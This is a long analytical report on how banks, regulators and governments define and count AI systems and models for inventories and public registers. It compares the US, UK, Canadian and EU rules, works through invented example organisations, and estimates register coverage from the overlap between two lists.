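| Hand-written rules | Not mentioned in the definition | Excluded unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them | Not models, but complex and important ones may need similar care |
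| Generative AI | Not mentioned in the definition | Excluded | Can count |
| Retired models | Listed if recent | Not mentioned | Listed |
| Firms covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion | Those with approval to use their own models to calculate capital |

The guidance does not define "complex", so a bank could make the fairly weak argument that a scorecard that fits on one printed page is too simple to be a model. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no theory behind it, but regression rests on statistical theory. Still, banks have less to go on than before, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

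A footnote describes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the guidance. The guidance still covers other machine learning, so a neural network that a bank uses to score payments for fraud counts as a model. A language model that reads the same payments and flags suspicious ones is outside the guidance, although it does the same job. The supervisors let each bank decide what controls such tools need.

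The new guidance also weakens the expectation that banks keep an inventory. In 2011 the supervisors wrote that banks "should" maintain one, whereas the new guidance describes doing so as "common industry practice". It drops the rule about separate entries for variations and the instruction that internal auditors check the list for completeness. Supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance still suggests that banks identify even the models they consider immaterial and watch whether those models become more important.

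A large US bank could therefore shorten its inventory by removing simple spreadsheets, rule-based programs and retired models in the same year it gave all its staff a language model. The total would fall while the bank's use of AI grew. Banks don't have to do this, and many may keep their older lists because they have already compiled them.

### The British and Canadian definitions

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect on 17 May 2024. Its definition of a model resembles the American one of 2011 but allows qualitative output, so a tool that produces text can be a model. The official 2023 summary of SS1/23 applies the principles to every model that informs business decisions, including vendor models, "regardless of technology".

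The phrase about business decisions gives a bank good reason to list a vendor's chatbot that loan officers rely on to summarise applicants' finances, because its output informs a decision. The bank could reasonably leave out a chatbot that only tells customers when a branch opens. To list a chatbot, the bank would also have to accept that a language model is a "quantitative method", which the definition still requires. The authority does not address that question directly, but in its own work on AI it treats machine-learning models as covered.

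The British principles do not count rules that people wrote as models, but the authority notes that such rules are becoming "vastly more complex". Where they are complex and materially affect business decisions, firms should consider applying the same controls to them. A bank could then manage a tool like a model without counting it as one.

SS1/23 covers only banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Smaller firms may follow it voluntarily. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarified that a firm does not have to meet SS1/23's principles to get that permission, and has 12 months to comply after getting it.

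Canada's Guideline E-23 expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises the country's federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Canadian banks will then have much less room than American ones to argue that a new AI tool is not a model.

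An American bank's London subsidiary may thus have to list a chatbot that the head office can leave out under its own supervisor's rules, even if both use the same software for the same purpose.

### Recording AI agents and AI inside purchased software

US supervisors are now asking about the tools that the 2026 guidance leaves out. They had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of which are far below the $30 billion mark. In September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining banks' AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

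On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. It calls these technologies "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers whatever the law already defined as AI. The legal definition it cites is close to the OECD's 2019 wording. When OCC staff list the agency's own tools for the federal inventory, they use a different definition from the one its examiners use at banks.

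The framework bases risk more on what could go wrong and how much freedom a tool has to act than on how sophisticated the tool is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. A bank might leave the agent out of its model inventory because people wrote its rules, and it would also leave out the drafting tool if that tool were generative.

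According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may record the following about an agent before it goes into use:

- what it is and is not for
- who or what can start it
- which data and systems it can reach
- what actions it can take
- when a person must review or suspend it

The bank's inventory may link these limits to the agent's owner, its origin and its degree of autonomy. The OCC says a bank "may" do all this and sets no requirements.

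These details suggest a unit to count, though the OCC does not prescribe one. Suppose a bank uses one language model for two agents, one that answers employees' questions about holiday leave and one that refunds card fees to customers. A list of models would have at most one entry, which couldn't describe both agents because only the second can move money. A list based on permissions would have two entries, but it would need updating more often, since an engineer can give an agent access to another system in minutes without changing the model.

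The framework also mentions agents that do not belong to the bank, such as one a customer uses to manage an account through the bank's website. These can affect the bank's systems as much as its own agents can. An inventory of the AI an organisation uses has no obvious place for them.

AI features inside purchased software are hard to inventory because a supplier can add one in a routine update, without a new contract that would prompt anyone to make an entry. A Dutch government body told auditors in 2024 that it could acquire AI this way without knowing. Banks have some protection if they follow the 2011 advice to make vendors explain a product's components, design and intended use. But the 2026 guidance acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over the code, data or method. In that case, the bank can record the product and what the feature does, but may not know how many models the feature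 uses.

### What British supervisors found

The best recent evidence on the quality of banks' inventories comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides on how firms manage AI and machine learning. Supervisors compared the inventories that firms had submitted with the firms' own policies and found some mismatches. For example, a policy might state that every AI model has at least medium complexity, while the inventory listed AI models as low complexity. This rating determines how thoroughly and how often a bank checks a model.

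The supervisors also found that a bank can overlook a major risk even if every entry in its inventory is correct. The bank may use the same technique in many countries or loan portfolios, and each use may look minor in its own row, but a flaw in the technique would affect all of them at once. According to the slides, inaccurate or missing information gives a bank an incomplete view of its total model risk.

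The authority presented the slides to 21 firms in October 2025, according to *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Bank of England (2026) later described the slides as observations on firms' compliance with SS1/23. They show that mismatches occur but do not give the number of firms that have them.

A second account supports this but is weaker evidence. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) met heads of model risk from 10 banks and building societies that month and reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how they classified and listed models. A consultancy has an interest in finding such gaps, and the meeting was confidential, so outsiders cannot check the details. Still, these institutions have specialist staff and a supervisor who reads their inventories, and companies without either are unlikely to have better lists.

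### Companies outside finance

Most other companies have no supervisor who asks for a model inventory, but many follow general standards. One is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. It calls for "mechanisms" to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. A company can therefore list its customer-facing systems in detail and its office software hardly at all. Because the framework calls for an inventory of systems, a company that listed models, as banks do, would have to regroup its entries.

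ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard that outside auditors can certify a company against. Under it, companies document the resources their AI systems depend on, including data, tools, computing power and staff expertise. Each company decides which of its activities the certified management system covers, so a certificate does not show that the company has a complete list of its AI. A software firm could obtain a certificate for one product and leave out its recruitment tools.

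### How a software registry counts

Engineers who build machine-learning models often keep a registry, a program that stores each trained model and records where it came from. In MLflow, a widely used open-source example, a team registers a model under a name, and each retrained model registered under that name gets the next version number. The team can also attach an alias, a movable label such as "champion", to one version. Other software loads whichever version has the label, so engineers can switch versions by moving it.

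A deployment is a running copy of a model that receives requests and returns predictions. It can outlast the model inside it. DataRobot, a commercial platform, lets users replace the model behind a deployment after a check that the new one is suitable, according to its documentation (*Deployment Model Replacement*). A company that counts deployments could therefore replace all its models in a year and report the same total.

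An invented example shows how far these counts can diverge. A bank wants to stop fraudulent card payments, which is one use case. It has two systems for this. The first checks each payment before approving it and uses one model for online purchases and another for purchases in shops. The second reviews the day's payments overnight, using a third model, and sends the suspicious ones to an analyst. The engineers have retrained the models at different times:

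| Model | System | Versions in the registry | Version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | Instant check | 5 | 5 |
| Shop purchases | Instant check | 4 | 3 |
| Overnight review | Overnight review | 2 | 2 |

The engineers went back to version 3 of the shop model because version 4 flagged too many honest customers. The fraud detector is one use case, two systems, three models and eleven versions, three of which are in use. If the online model runs in two data centres, there are also four deployments.

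Under the 2011 guidance, the bank would probably list three models. If it kept version 4 of the online model running for business customers, whose spending follows different patterns, that version would probably need its own validation and count as a fourth model. The bank would not list the other old versions separately, though it might mention them in a model's history.

The version numbers are still useful to a supervisor. SS1/23 expects firms to retest a model after a material change, or when material changes have built up over time, and the 2025 slides recommend tracking smaller changes too. The fifth version of the online model may behave very differently from the first, even if each retraining changed it only slightly, but the bank's inventory would list a single model throughout. Some models also adjust themselves continuously, and the slides warn that checking these every six months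 may not be enough. Unless engineers save each adjustment as a new version, the registry won't record the changes either.

### Turning a technical list into a legal one

A company that must comply with the EU AI Act might start with its registry, because engineers update it as part of their work. To produce a list of high-risk systems, its lawyers could delete the rows that the law does not cover. They would delete all eleven versions of the fraud detector, since the Act's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

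Deleting rows from the registry wouldn't produce a complete list, because some AI systems were never in it. Suppose the bank's personnel department uses a feature in purchased software to rank job applicants. The Act treats this as a high-risk use and gives the bank duties as the deployer, but the supplier runs the model on its own computers, so the bank's engineers never registered it. An expert system that assesses borrowers would also be missing because it has no trained model to store, although the European Commission would count it as AI.

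The bank's model inventory might not fill these gaps. The 2026 US guidance could exclude the expert system as rule-based software, and it would exclude the ranking feature if that feature used generative AI. A British inventory would probably include more systems, but it would also include market forecasts and capital calculations that the Act's high-risk rules do not cover.

Some rows would be impossible to classify. A language model that staff use both to draft emails and to compare job candidates has one row in the registry. Keeping that row would label the email drafting high-risk, and deleting it would hide the comparison of candidates. The registry records when a model was trained and how accurate it was, but usually not who relies on its output or for which decision, which are the facts the law depends on.

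The more reliable method is for the company to ask each department which software affects its decisions about customers, applicants or staff, and then link each answer to the models behind it. This is slower, and it depends on honest and well-informed answers, as California's survey did. But a company can check the answers against its purchasing records and its registry, and any tool that appears in only one of the three would need an explanation.

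## One set of tools under each rulebook, and how far real lists overlap

An agency can know all the software it uses and still not know how many entries to file in an AI inventory. An invented benefits agency with ten tools would file between two and ten entries, depending on which of the main rulebooks it followed. Real lists also disagree. In 2026 the Dutch national register had 1,507 entries and a Europe-wide collection of government AI had 168 Dutch records, but researchers could match only nine between the two.

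### Ten tools at one agency

The invented agency pays housing, childcare and sickness benefits. It has these tools:

- An eligibility calculator applies rules that officials wrote by hand to each claimant's income and household.
- A fraud score for housing benefit uses logistic regression. Caseworkers weigh it with other evidence.
- A fraud score for childcare benefit uses a machine-learning model. Staff investigate every claim it flags before they pay.
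- Face-matching software from a supplier compares an online applicant's photo with the one on an identity card.
- An office assistant, a commercial chatbot, drafts and summarises documents for staff in twelve offices.
- A public chatbot, which the agency commissioned, answers general questions on its website.
- A research prototype forecasts how long people will stay on benefits. Nobody has used it on a real claim.
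- A triage model learned from old cases which sickness claims to handle first. The agency retired it last year.
- A spam filter came with the email software.
- One language model, inside a single program, summarises medical reports, translates applications and answers caseworkers' legal questions about particular claims.

The table assumes that the agency belongs to each government in turn and follows its current rules. The EU has two columns, one for every system that meets the AI Act's definition in Article 3(1) and one for the systems that will need an entry in the EU database once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The last column shows how a bank would have listed the same tools under the 2011 US guidance. "Unclear" means officials could defend either answer, or the rules let them choose.

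| Tool | US federal list | Article 3(1) | EU database | Dutch register | UK records | Canadian register | Bank-style list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility calculator | Out | Out | Out | In | Unclear | Unclear | Out |
| Regression fraud score | In | Unclear | Unclear | In | In | Unclear | In |
| Machine-learning fraud score | In | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| Face matching | In | In | Unclear | Unclear | In | In | In |
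| Office assistant | Out | In | Out | Unclear | Out | Unclear | Out |
| Public chatbot | In | In | Out | Unclear | In | In | Out |
| Research prototype | Unclear | In | Out | Unclear | Out | Unclear | In |
| Retired triage model | In | In | Out | Unclear | In | In | In |
| Spam filter | Out | In | Out | Unclear | Out | Out | Unclear |
| Language model, three uses | In (2–3 entries) | In (1) | In (1) | In (1) | In (1) | In (1) | Out |
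| **Total entries** | **7–9** | **8–9** | **2–4** | **4–10** | **6–7** | **5–9** | **5–6** |

Only the machine-learning fraud score is certain to be on every list. The US and Article 3(1) totals are almost the same, but just five tools are certain to be on both lists. The US list leaves out the office assistant and the spam filter, but its total is similar because it includes the language model more than once.

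The EU database column counts each system once, but the agency would also have to register its own use of every high-risk system, so there could be more rows.

### Which decision causes each gap

Three of the four decisions behind a total determine whether a tool gets onto a list. The counting unit is missing from this table because it affects only how many entries a listed tool adds:

| Rulebook | Tools that are out | Tools that are unclear |
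|---|---|---|
| US federal list | Definition: calculator. Exclusion: office assistant, spam filter | Exclusion: prototype, one use of the language model |
| Article 3(1) | Definition: calculator | Definition: regression score |
| EU database | Definition: calculator. Exclusion: prototype, triage model. Threshold: office assistant, public chatbot, spam filter | Definition: regression score. Threshold: face matching |
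| Dutch register | None | Threshold: face matching, office assistant, public chatbot, spam filter. Exclusion: prototype, triage model |
| UK records | Threshold: office assistant, spam filter. Exclusion: prototype | Definition: calculator |
| Canadian register | Exclusion: spam filter | Definition: calculator, regression score. Exclusion: office assistant, prototype |
| Bank-style list | Definition: calculator, office assistant, public chatbot, language model | Definition: spam filter |

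The definition of AI mostly affects the two oldest kinds of tool, the calculator and the regression score. The calculator is certain to be listed only in the Netherlands, although every claimant's case passes through it. The regression score is uncertain in the EU because people disagree about what the European Commission excluded in 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagrees in its response, *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), using benefits decisions as its example. It notes that the Commission distinguished adjustments that make a calculation run better from adjustments to a "decision making model". ICCL concludes that a regression that scores claimants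 is AI because it is part of a decision about them. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the passage is about systems that adjust themselves and this score stays fixed after training.

The language model counts as one model or one system, but it has three uses, so a US agency would normally file three entries for it. The agency might file only two, because OMB lets agencies report "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" in the separate file of common tasks. The office assistant could change the count much more, because without consolidated reporting each of the twelve offices might have to file its own entry in the main list, which would raise the US total to between 19 and 21.

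Scope exclusions often depend on a tool's stage. Whether the prototype belongs on the US list depends on whether the researchers are building a tool for the agency or only want to learn why people stay on benefits. A bank would list it either way, because the 2011 guidance covered models under development. The agency can drop the triage model from the US list after its one extra year, so the agency's total could fall next year even though its software has not changed.

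The risk threshold causes the largest gap within one law. Under the AI Act, eight or nine of the ten tools are AI systems, but only two to four would need an entry in the database. The prototype and the triage model are excluded because of their stage. The assistant, the public chatbot and the spam filter fall below the threshold because none has a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses.

### Where the EU threshold falls

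The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of that threshold, including examples for public benefits. In one example, which closely resembles the childcare fraud score, a system flags a claim and a caseworker decides whether it is fraudulent. The system is high-risk even though a person makes the decision, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

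The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud doesn't cover the agency's fraud score, because it applies only to credit scoring. The agency must register the score even if a bank uses the same technique in an unregistered fraud detector.

The European Commission also judges risk by the purpose the provider intends, so a person's involvement does not by itself make a high-risk use harmless. Human review can support an exemption only if it helps to show that the system does narrow or preparatory work. Under the American "principal basis" test, by contrast, the agency might avoid the high-impact label for its housing score, though the score would stay on the list.

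Under the draft, a chatbot is high-risk if it answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim, because the answers influence the decision. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the claimant's age, is exempt. Software that translates applications is also exempt, as is software that summarises medical reports the caseworker must also review. The agency's language model program does one high-risk job and two exempt ones, so it counts as one high-risk system and gets one entry.

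Splitting the program into three would not help the agency avoid registration. The European Commission treats linked systems as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. If the translator really were separate, it would count as exempt, but exempt systems also need an entry, so the split could lengthen the list.

Face matching is harder to classify. The Act's biometrics entry excludes software that only confirms people are who they say they are. But if a failed match stops a claim, an official could argue that the software is part of a linked system for deciding on benefits. These examples come from a draft, so the Commission may still change them.

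### Which questions the registers ask

The four decisions determine which tools are on a list. How much a reader learns about each tool depends on the questions on the form and on whether agencies answer them. Das and Guha studied both in their comparison of 8,368 records from 72 countries. They cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only three had a compulsory list of uses and another ten had a voluntary one.

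Das and Guha searched for registers between 26 June and 11 July 2026 and found 17 national sources. They could not use three of these as sources in their own right, because Australia's was open only to members, and China's and India's let visitors look up entries but offered no data to download. They added two international collections. The paper reports 17 instruments but compares 120 pairs, which is the number of pairs among 16 instruments.

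Registers use different words for similar questions. One may ask whether "human review" is required and another whether a person is "involved in the final decision". Das and Guha grouped such questions into 23 shared fields and checked which instruments had each one. Some of the most common and the rarest were:

| Field | Instruments that include it |
|---|---|
| System name | All |
| Responsible organisation | All |
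| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage, such as pilot or in use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| How to appeal | 1 (US) |

Nearly all the lists therefore have fields for a system's name and who runs it, but very few have fields for its risks or how to address them.

Das and Guha tested whether newer registers copy older ones until the forms look alike. They divided the number of fields that two instruments share by the number that appear in either, so forms with nothing in common score 0 and forms with the same fields score 1. The average was 0.53. Instruments adopted within two years of each other scored 0.540, and those further apart scored 0.504. When Das and Guha shuffled the adoption dates at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18% of the time, so the gap could easily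 be due to chance.

### Structural and reporting omission

Suppose the childcare score wrongly flags a parent's claim, and she looks in a register to find out how to appeal. In most countries, the register has no field for this, which Das and Guha call a structural omission. In the United States the field exists, but the agency may have left it blank, which is a reporting omission.

The parent learns nothing in either case. Each agency can fix its own reporting omissions, but only the body that designs the form can fix a structural omission. A high completion rate can also be misleading, because a short form is easier to complete.

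The sample had 187 fields, counting each field once for every instrument whose form included it. Agencies had filled in 115 of these (61.5%) for every record, and 24 (12.8%) for fewer than half. In Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore, every field was filled in for every record. The US inventory had the lowest average completion, 54.9%, but it also had the longest form, with 21 of the 23 distinct fields, compared with five for Argentina and eight for Singapore.

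Multiplying the number of fields by the completion rate gives a fairer comparison. The average US entry has roughly eleven or twelve answers, more than twice as many as an entry in Argentina's complete register. That figure is approximate because some US questions, such as the one about appeals, apply only to deployed high-impact uses, so many blanks in those fields are allowed.

In their study of the US list, Das and colleagues allowed for this by sorting each response into one of six groups: a substantive answer, an explicit "no", "not applicable", blank, unknown or withheld. Only a blank where the rules required an answer clearly counts as an agency's failure to report. Readers of the public file can't tell whether an empty cell is such a failure without studying the instructions.

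The registers also list systems at different stages, as the invented agency's lists do. Systems in operation made up 97.5% of Mexico's records and 91% of the Dutch ones, while systems in development made up 65.5% of Colombia's. Leaving unfinished projects out of a register makes a government look more advanced, so these figures don't show that Colombia is slower to put AI into use.

### Two lists for the same country

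For some countries, researchers can check a national list against an independent one. Public Sector Tech Watch (PSTW) collects cases of government technology from across Europe, including countries outside the EU such as Norway and the United Kingdom. Das and Guha searched the national registers for the AI projects recorded in PSTW. They also compared several countries' registers with a smaller collection from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development.

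They compared titles, organisations, web links, dates and descriptions to find possible pairs, which produced 490 candidates. They then reviewed the candidates by hand and accepted 81 as the same system. They did not count doubtful pairs. Four comparisons with PSTW account for 80 of the 81 matches:

| Country | National list | PSTW | Matched | Share of PSTW's records found in the national list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
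| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 73.8% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21.3% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4.4% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5.4% |

The British and European lists are almost the same length, but they share only six systems. The other 256 each appear on just one of the lists.

A longer national list does not overlap more either. The Dutch register is by far the largest of the four, but it matches only about one in twenty of PSTW's Dutch records. Norway's list is about an eighth as long and matches nearly three quarters of PSTW's Norwegian records.

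### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists use overlaps like these to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The same reasoning gives an estimate from two lists:

estimated total = (records on the first list × records on the second list) ÷ matches

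The 65 Norwegian records in PSTW serve as the second sample. The national list contains 48 of them, or about 74%. If its 179 records cover the same share of all Norwegian government AI, the total would be about 242.

Das and Guha published the counts but did not make this calculation, so the following estimates are simple arithmetic on their figures and not findings of their study:

| Country | Different records on the two lists | Two-list estimate |
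|---|---|---|
| Norway | 196 | about 242 |
| France | 183 | about 565 |
| United Kingdom | 262 | about 2,990 |
| Netherlands | 1,666 | about 28,000 |

The method works only if both lists cover the same kind of thing, if a system's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other, and if researchers recognise nearly every match. The four comparisons meet these conditions to very different degrees, so it is not safe to conclude from the estimates that the Dutch government has more than a hundred times as many AI systems as the Norwegian government, or that the largest register in the table covers about 5% of them.

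### When the lists count different things

The Dutch figure is the least reliable because the two lists have different scopes. The national register covers algorithms of every kind, including tools like the invented agency's eligibility calculator. Das and Guha used only PSTW records that listed AI as the main technology. A Dutch entry for a set of hand-written rules could therefore never have a match, but it still increases the first number in the formula. If only a third of the 1,507 entries were AI, and all nine matches were among them, the estimate would fall from about 28,000 to about 9,400.

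The counting unit can inflate the estimate too. A collection of projects might describe a parking program once, while forty Dutch municipalities each file an entry for it, and a one-to-one match would leave 39 entries unmatched. The estimate would then be forty times as high as if both lists counted products.

Norway's figure is more believable because its two lists seem to count similar things. Peljto and colleagues describe the Norwegian overview as a catalogue of projects in a national data portal, and PSTW also collects individual cases. But the overview has no published definitions of its fields, so an outsider can't check exactly what counts as a project.

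Even a high overlap can be misleading. If both lists favour projects that agencies like to publicise, they will share many entries and miss the same less publicised ones, which makes the estimate too low. There is some sign of this in Norway, where 33 of the 48 PSTW records that matched the national list were pilots, compared with 6 of the 17 that did not match. Because matched projects differed from the others, the estimate of 242 may be too low.

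The formula can be tested on the invented agency, which is known to have ten tools. The six tools certain to have a British record include both tools certain to be in the EU database, so the formula gives 6 × 2 ÷ 2, or six tools. Both rulebooks pick out tools that affect the public, so the spam filter and the office assistant are on neither list and don't affect the result. The bank-style list has five certain entries, one of which is also certain to be in the EU database. Using these two lists gives 5 × 2 ÷ 1, or ten. This is correct only by luck, and an official without a complete list could not tell which estimate to trust.

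### When researchers miss a match

Missed matches always raise the estimate, because the formula divides by the number of matches. The effect is largest when there are few. One more match would lower Norway's estimate by about five, but the Dutch estimate by about 2,800. If the researchers had found only half of the true Dutch matches, the right estimate would be about 14,000. Chance also matters with so few Dutch matches, since a slightly different set of PSTW cases could have produced five or fourteen, for an estimate of about 51,000 or 18,000.

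Das and Guha give several reasons why they may have missed some matches. The lists use different names, languages and units, and their owners update them at different times. The researchers also used the language model GPT-5 to translate documents into English, and two translations of the same title may differ. They had no complete set of correct matches to check against, so nobody knows how many they missed. They describe an unmatched record only as one without a "verified counterpart".

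Matching is difficult even between two versions of the same list. Das and colleagues linked 1,332 pairs between the 2024 and 2025 US inventories. With that number of matches, the formula gives about 5,780 uses of AI, far more than either list contains. Some of the excess comes from true matches they missed. The rest comes from uses that agencies began or dropped between the two years, since the formula assumes that the total stays the same.

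An estimate based on a single match is even less informative. The federal inventory shares one system with the smaller international collection, which had ten US records, and the formula turns that into an estimate of 36,110. Mexico and Uruguay had no matches, so the formula gives no estimate for them.

The unmatched records are more useful than the estimates. PSTW has 159 Dutch records, 129 British, 63 French and 17 Norwegian that the researchers could not find in the national lists. Officials could check whether each one is a match the researchers missed, a system the national rules leave out, or an entry that someone should have filed.

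## What oversight loses when it depends on the list

Officials can follow up on records missing from a national list only when a second list exists. Legislators, auditors and people with complaints usually have only one list. If its definition of an AI system is unclear, they lose information at several points, from when an office decides whether to file an entry to when someone compares this year's list with last year's.

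### Where oversight breaks down

The legal duties that apply to a tool often depend on whether it is on the list and how it is labelled. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a bank that decides its regression score is not AI will leave it out of the EU database and skip the risk management and human oversight that the AI Act requires, because all of these duties depend on the same definition of AI.

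The organisation that would have to do the extra work usually chooses the label. The Federal Bureau of Prisons, for example, chose not to label PATTERN, its reoffending score, as high-impact. This can happen without bad faith. An official who sincerely believes that staff make the decision spares her office a set of questions by saying so, while a more cautious colleague makes more work for his office. Over hundreds of entries, that difference in workload probably leads to fewer systems being labelled high-impact.

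Auditors who sample from the list may miss the worst cases. Suppose an agency has 40 listed tools and 20 unlisted ones. If 36 of the listed tools have proper safeguards, auditors who draw a fair sample will estimate that about 90% of the agency's tools have them. But an office that overlooked the inventory may well have overlooked other rules. If only 6 of the unlisted tools have safeguards, the true rate is 42 out of 60, or 70%. A larger sample would not help, because it would come from the same 40 tools. GAO's 2023 audit had the same limit, so it could not have found a tool like the Small Business Administration's unlisted fraud pilot.

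A total of zero can mean that an organisation has no AI or that nobody there recognised it. The second probably explains the zero in California's first inventory. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research on city technology in which government employees did not regard automated licence plate readers as AI, or even software that uses facial recognition to compare photos with police booking photos. If asked to list their AI, these employees could have left out both in good faith.

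A change in inventory rules can look like a change in AI use. A congressional committee that took NASA's jump from 18 uses to 425 for a surge in adoption might investigate an agency where little had changed. Changes in an agency's answers can also be hard to interpret. Das and colleagues examined a question about the security approval that federal information systems need. The Interior Department mostly answered yes in 2024 and mostly no in 2025, and its answer changed from yes to no for 52 uses. The files do not show whether the department had changed its process or read the question differently.

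Without stable identifiers, it is hard to follow an AI use from one release to the next. Das and colleagues could trace only 150 uses through all three releases from 2023 to 2025, although the first release had 710 entries. Someone who complained about a tool in 2023 may never learn whether the agency fixed it, renamed it or dropped it. Even if she finds the right entry, an answer about safeguards may have disappeared, and she can't tell from the latest file whether OMB removed the question, a new label made it inapplicable, the agency left it blank, or the tool itself changed.

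A patient reader can correct a growth rate and match many renamed entries by hand, but missing entries and doubtful labels do more damage because the evidence needed to correct them is mostly outside the list.

### What an imperfect list can still do

Lists with different purposes do not have to agree. A bank counts what its validators must test, while a city counts what its residents may want to question, so the two counts would match only by coincidence. Different purposes also explain much of the gap between the Dutch audit and the national register. But they do not justify different answers from two offices that apply the same rule to the same tool.

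Incomplete lists can also be useful to the organisations that fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen's research on Dutch registers, described by Peljto and colleagues, found that registering a tool makes civil servants consider whether it is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". A study of six Dutch public organisations reported similar effects. But supervisors and watchdog groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use to them. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's audit office could not tell whom the city's register was meant to inform.

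There is better evidence for registers as a management tool than as a means of public scrutiny. Even the management benefit depends on the definition of AI, because an office that doesn't recognise its tool as AI never goes through the process of registering it.

Inventories do give outsiders some useful information. Tech Policy Press' *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency* says the public knows about a Veterans Affairs system called the PRF model because the department listed it. It also notes that Homeland Security's inventory flagged 29 high-risk systems and documented efforts to reduce the risks of 24, so readers knew to ask about the other five. Although an entry is good evidence that a tool exists, a missing entry is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

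### The debate over defining AI

Scholars disagree about whether a better definition of AI would help or whether lawmakers should stop relying on the term. Krafft and colleagues tried to improve the definition by studying how experts use the word. In 2019 they asked 98 AI researchers to rate six technologies without defining AI for them. Most counted Apple's assistant Siri (93%), licence plate readers (80%) and booking-photo software (74%) as AI. A smaller majority (60%) counted the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Only 11% counted an infrared camera, and nobody counted binoculars.

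Krafft and colleagues then compared how researchers and policymakers define AI. In a second survey of 86 researchers, about two thirds preferred definitions based on rational thought or behaviour to those that compared AI with humans. Fifteen of 40 policy documents did not define AI, and 57% of the definitions in the rest compared it with people. Krafft's team argues that human comparisons direct attention to future machines and away from tools already in use.

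This second finding is weaker than it looks. The policy documents were mostly ethics guidelines, some from companies and campaign groups, and few were laws. The first survey also asked for written definitions, but only 18 researchers supplied one, and the two people who sorted the definitions into types initially agreed on only 56% of them. The ratings of particular technologies are more useful for inventories. Researchers largely agreed about licence plate readers, which city staff had not recognised as AI, so a form that gives officials examples might work better than one with only a definition.

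Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's 2019 definition because it covered existing tools and a non-expert could apply it. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, considers such wording far too broad, since a program that plays games also pursues goals and affects its surroundings. He argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers. Instead, they should start from the risk they want to reduce and define the technical approach, the application or the capability that causes it. He judged each option against six requirements for a legal definition:

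| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approach (how it is made) | Application (what it is for) | Capability (what it can do) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what needs no regulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Includes everything that does | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to apply | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
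| Copes with new technology | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

No single option covers everything that needs regulation. Schuett recommends combining them, for example in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". But each added condition can exclude harmful systems as well as harmless ones. A police force could buy face-matching software trained by another method and escape that law. Such gaps may be acceptable in a law that imposes expensive duties, but they are a serious fault in an inventory, which people use to find out what exists.

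Technical approaches are also harder to identify than Schuett assumes. A later version of his article praises the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, in which he saw the term "AI" as an "empty shell" because a list of techniques and a list of sensitive uses determined what the law covered. According to Poretschkin, legislators dropped the list of techniques because critics objected that it included general statistical methods and would cover ordinary software. An intermediate draft named logistic regression as machine learning, but the final Act does not. The Act now relies on the word "infers" in place of the list.

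Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, offers a broad definition and a narrower one within it. The broad definition is for laws that study or list systems, and covers any tool that uses computation to help government make or carry out decisions, even a single formula. The narrow one is for laws that ban systems or impose demanding requirements such as audits, and covers systems that aid or replace decisions affecting people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety.

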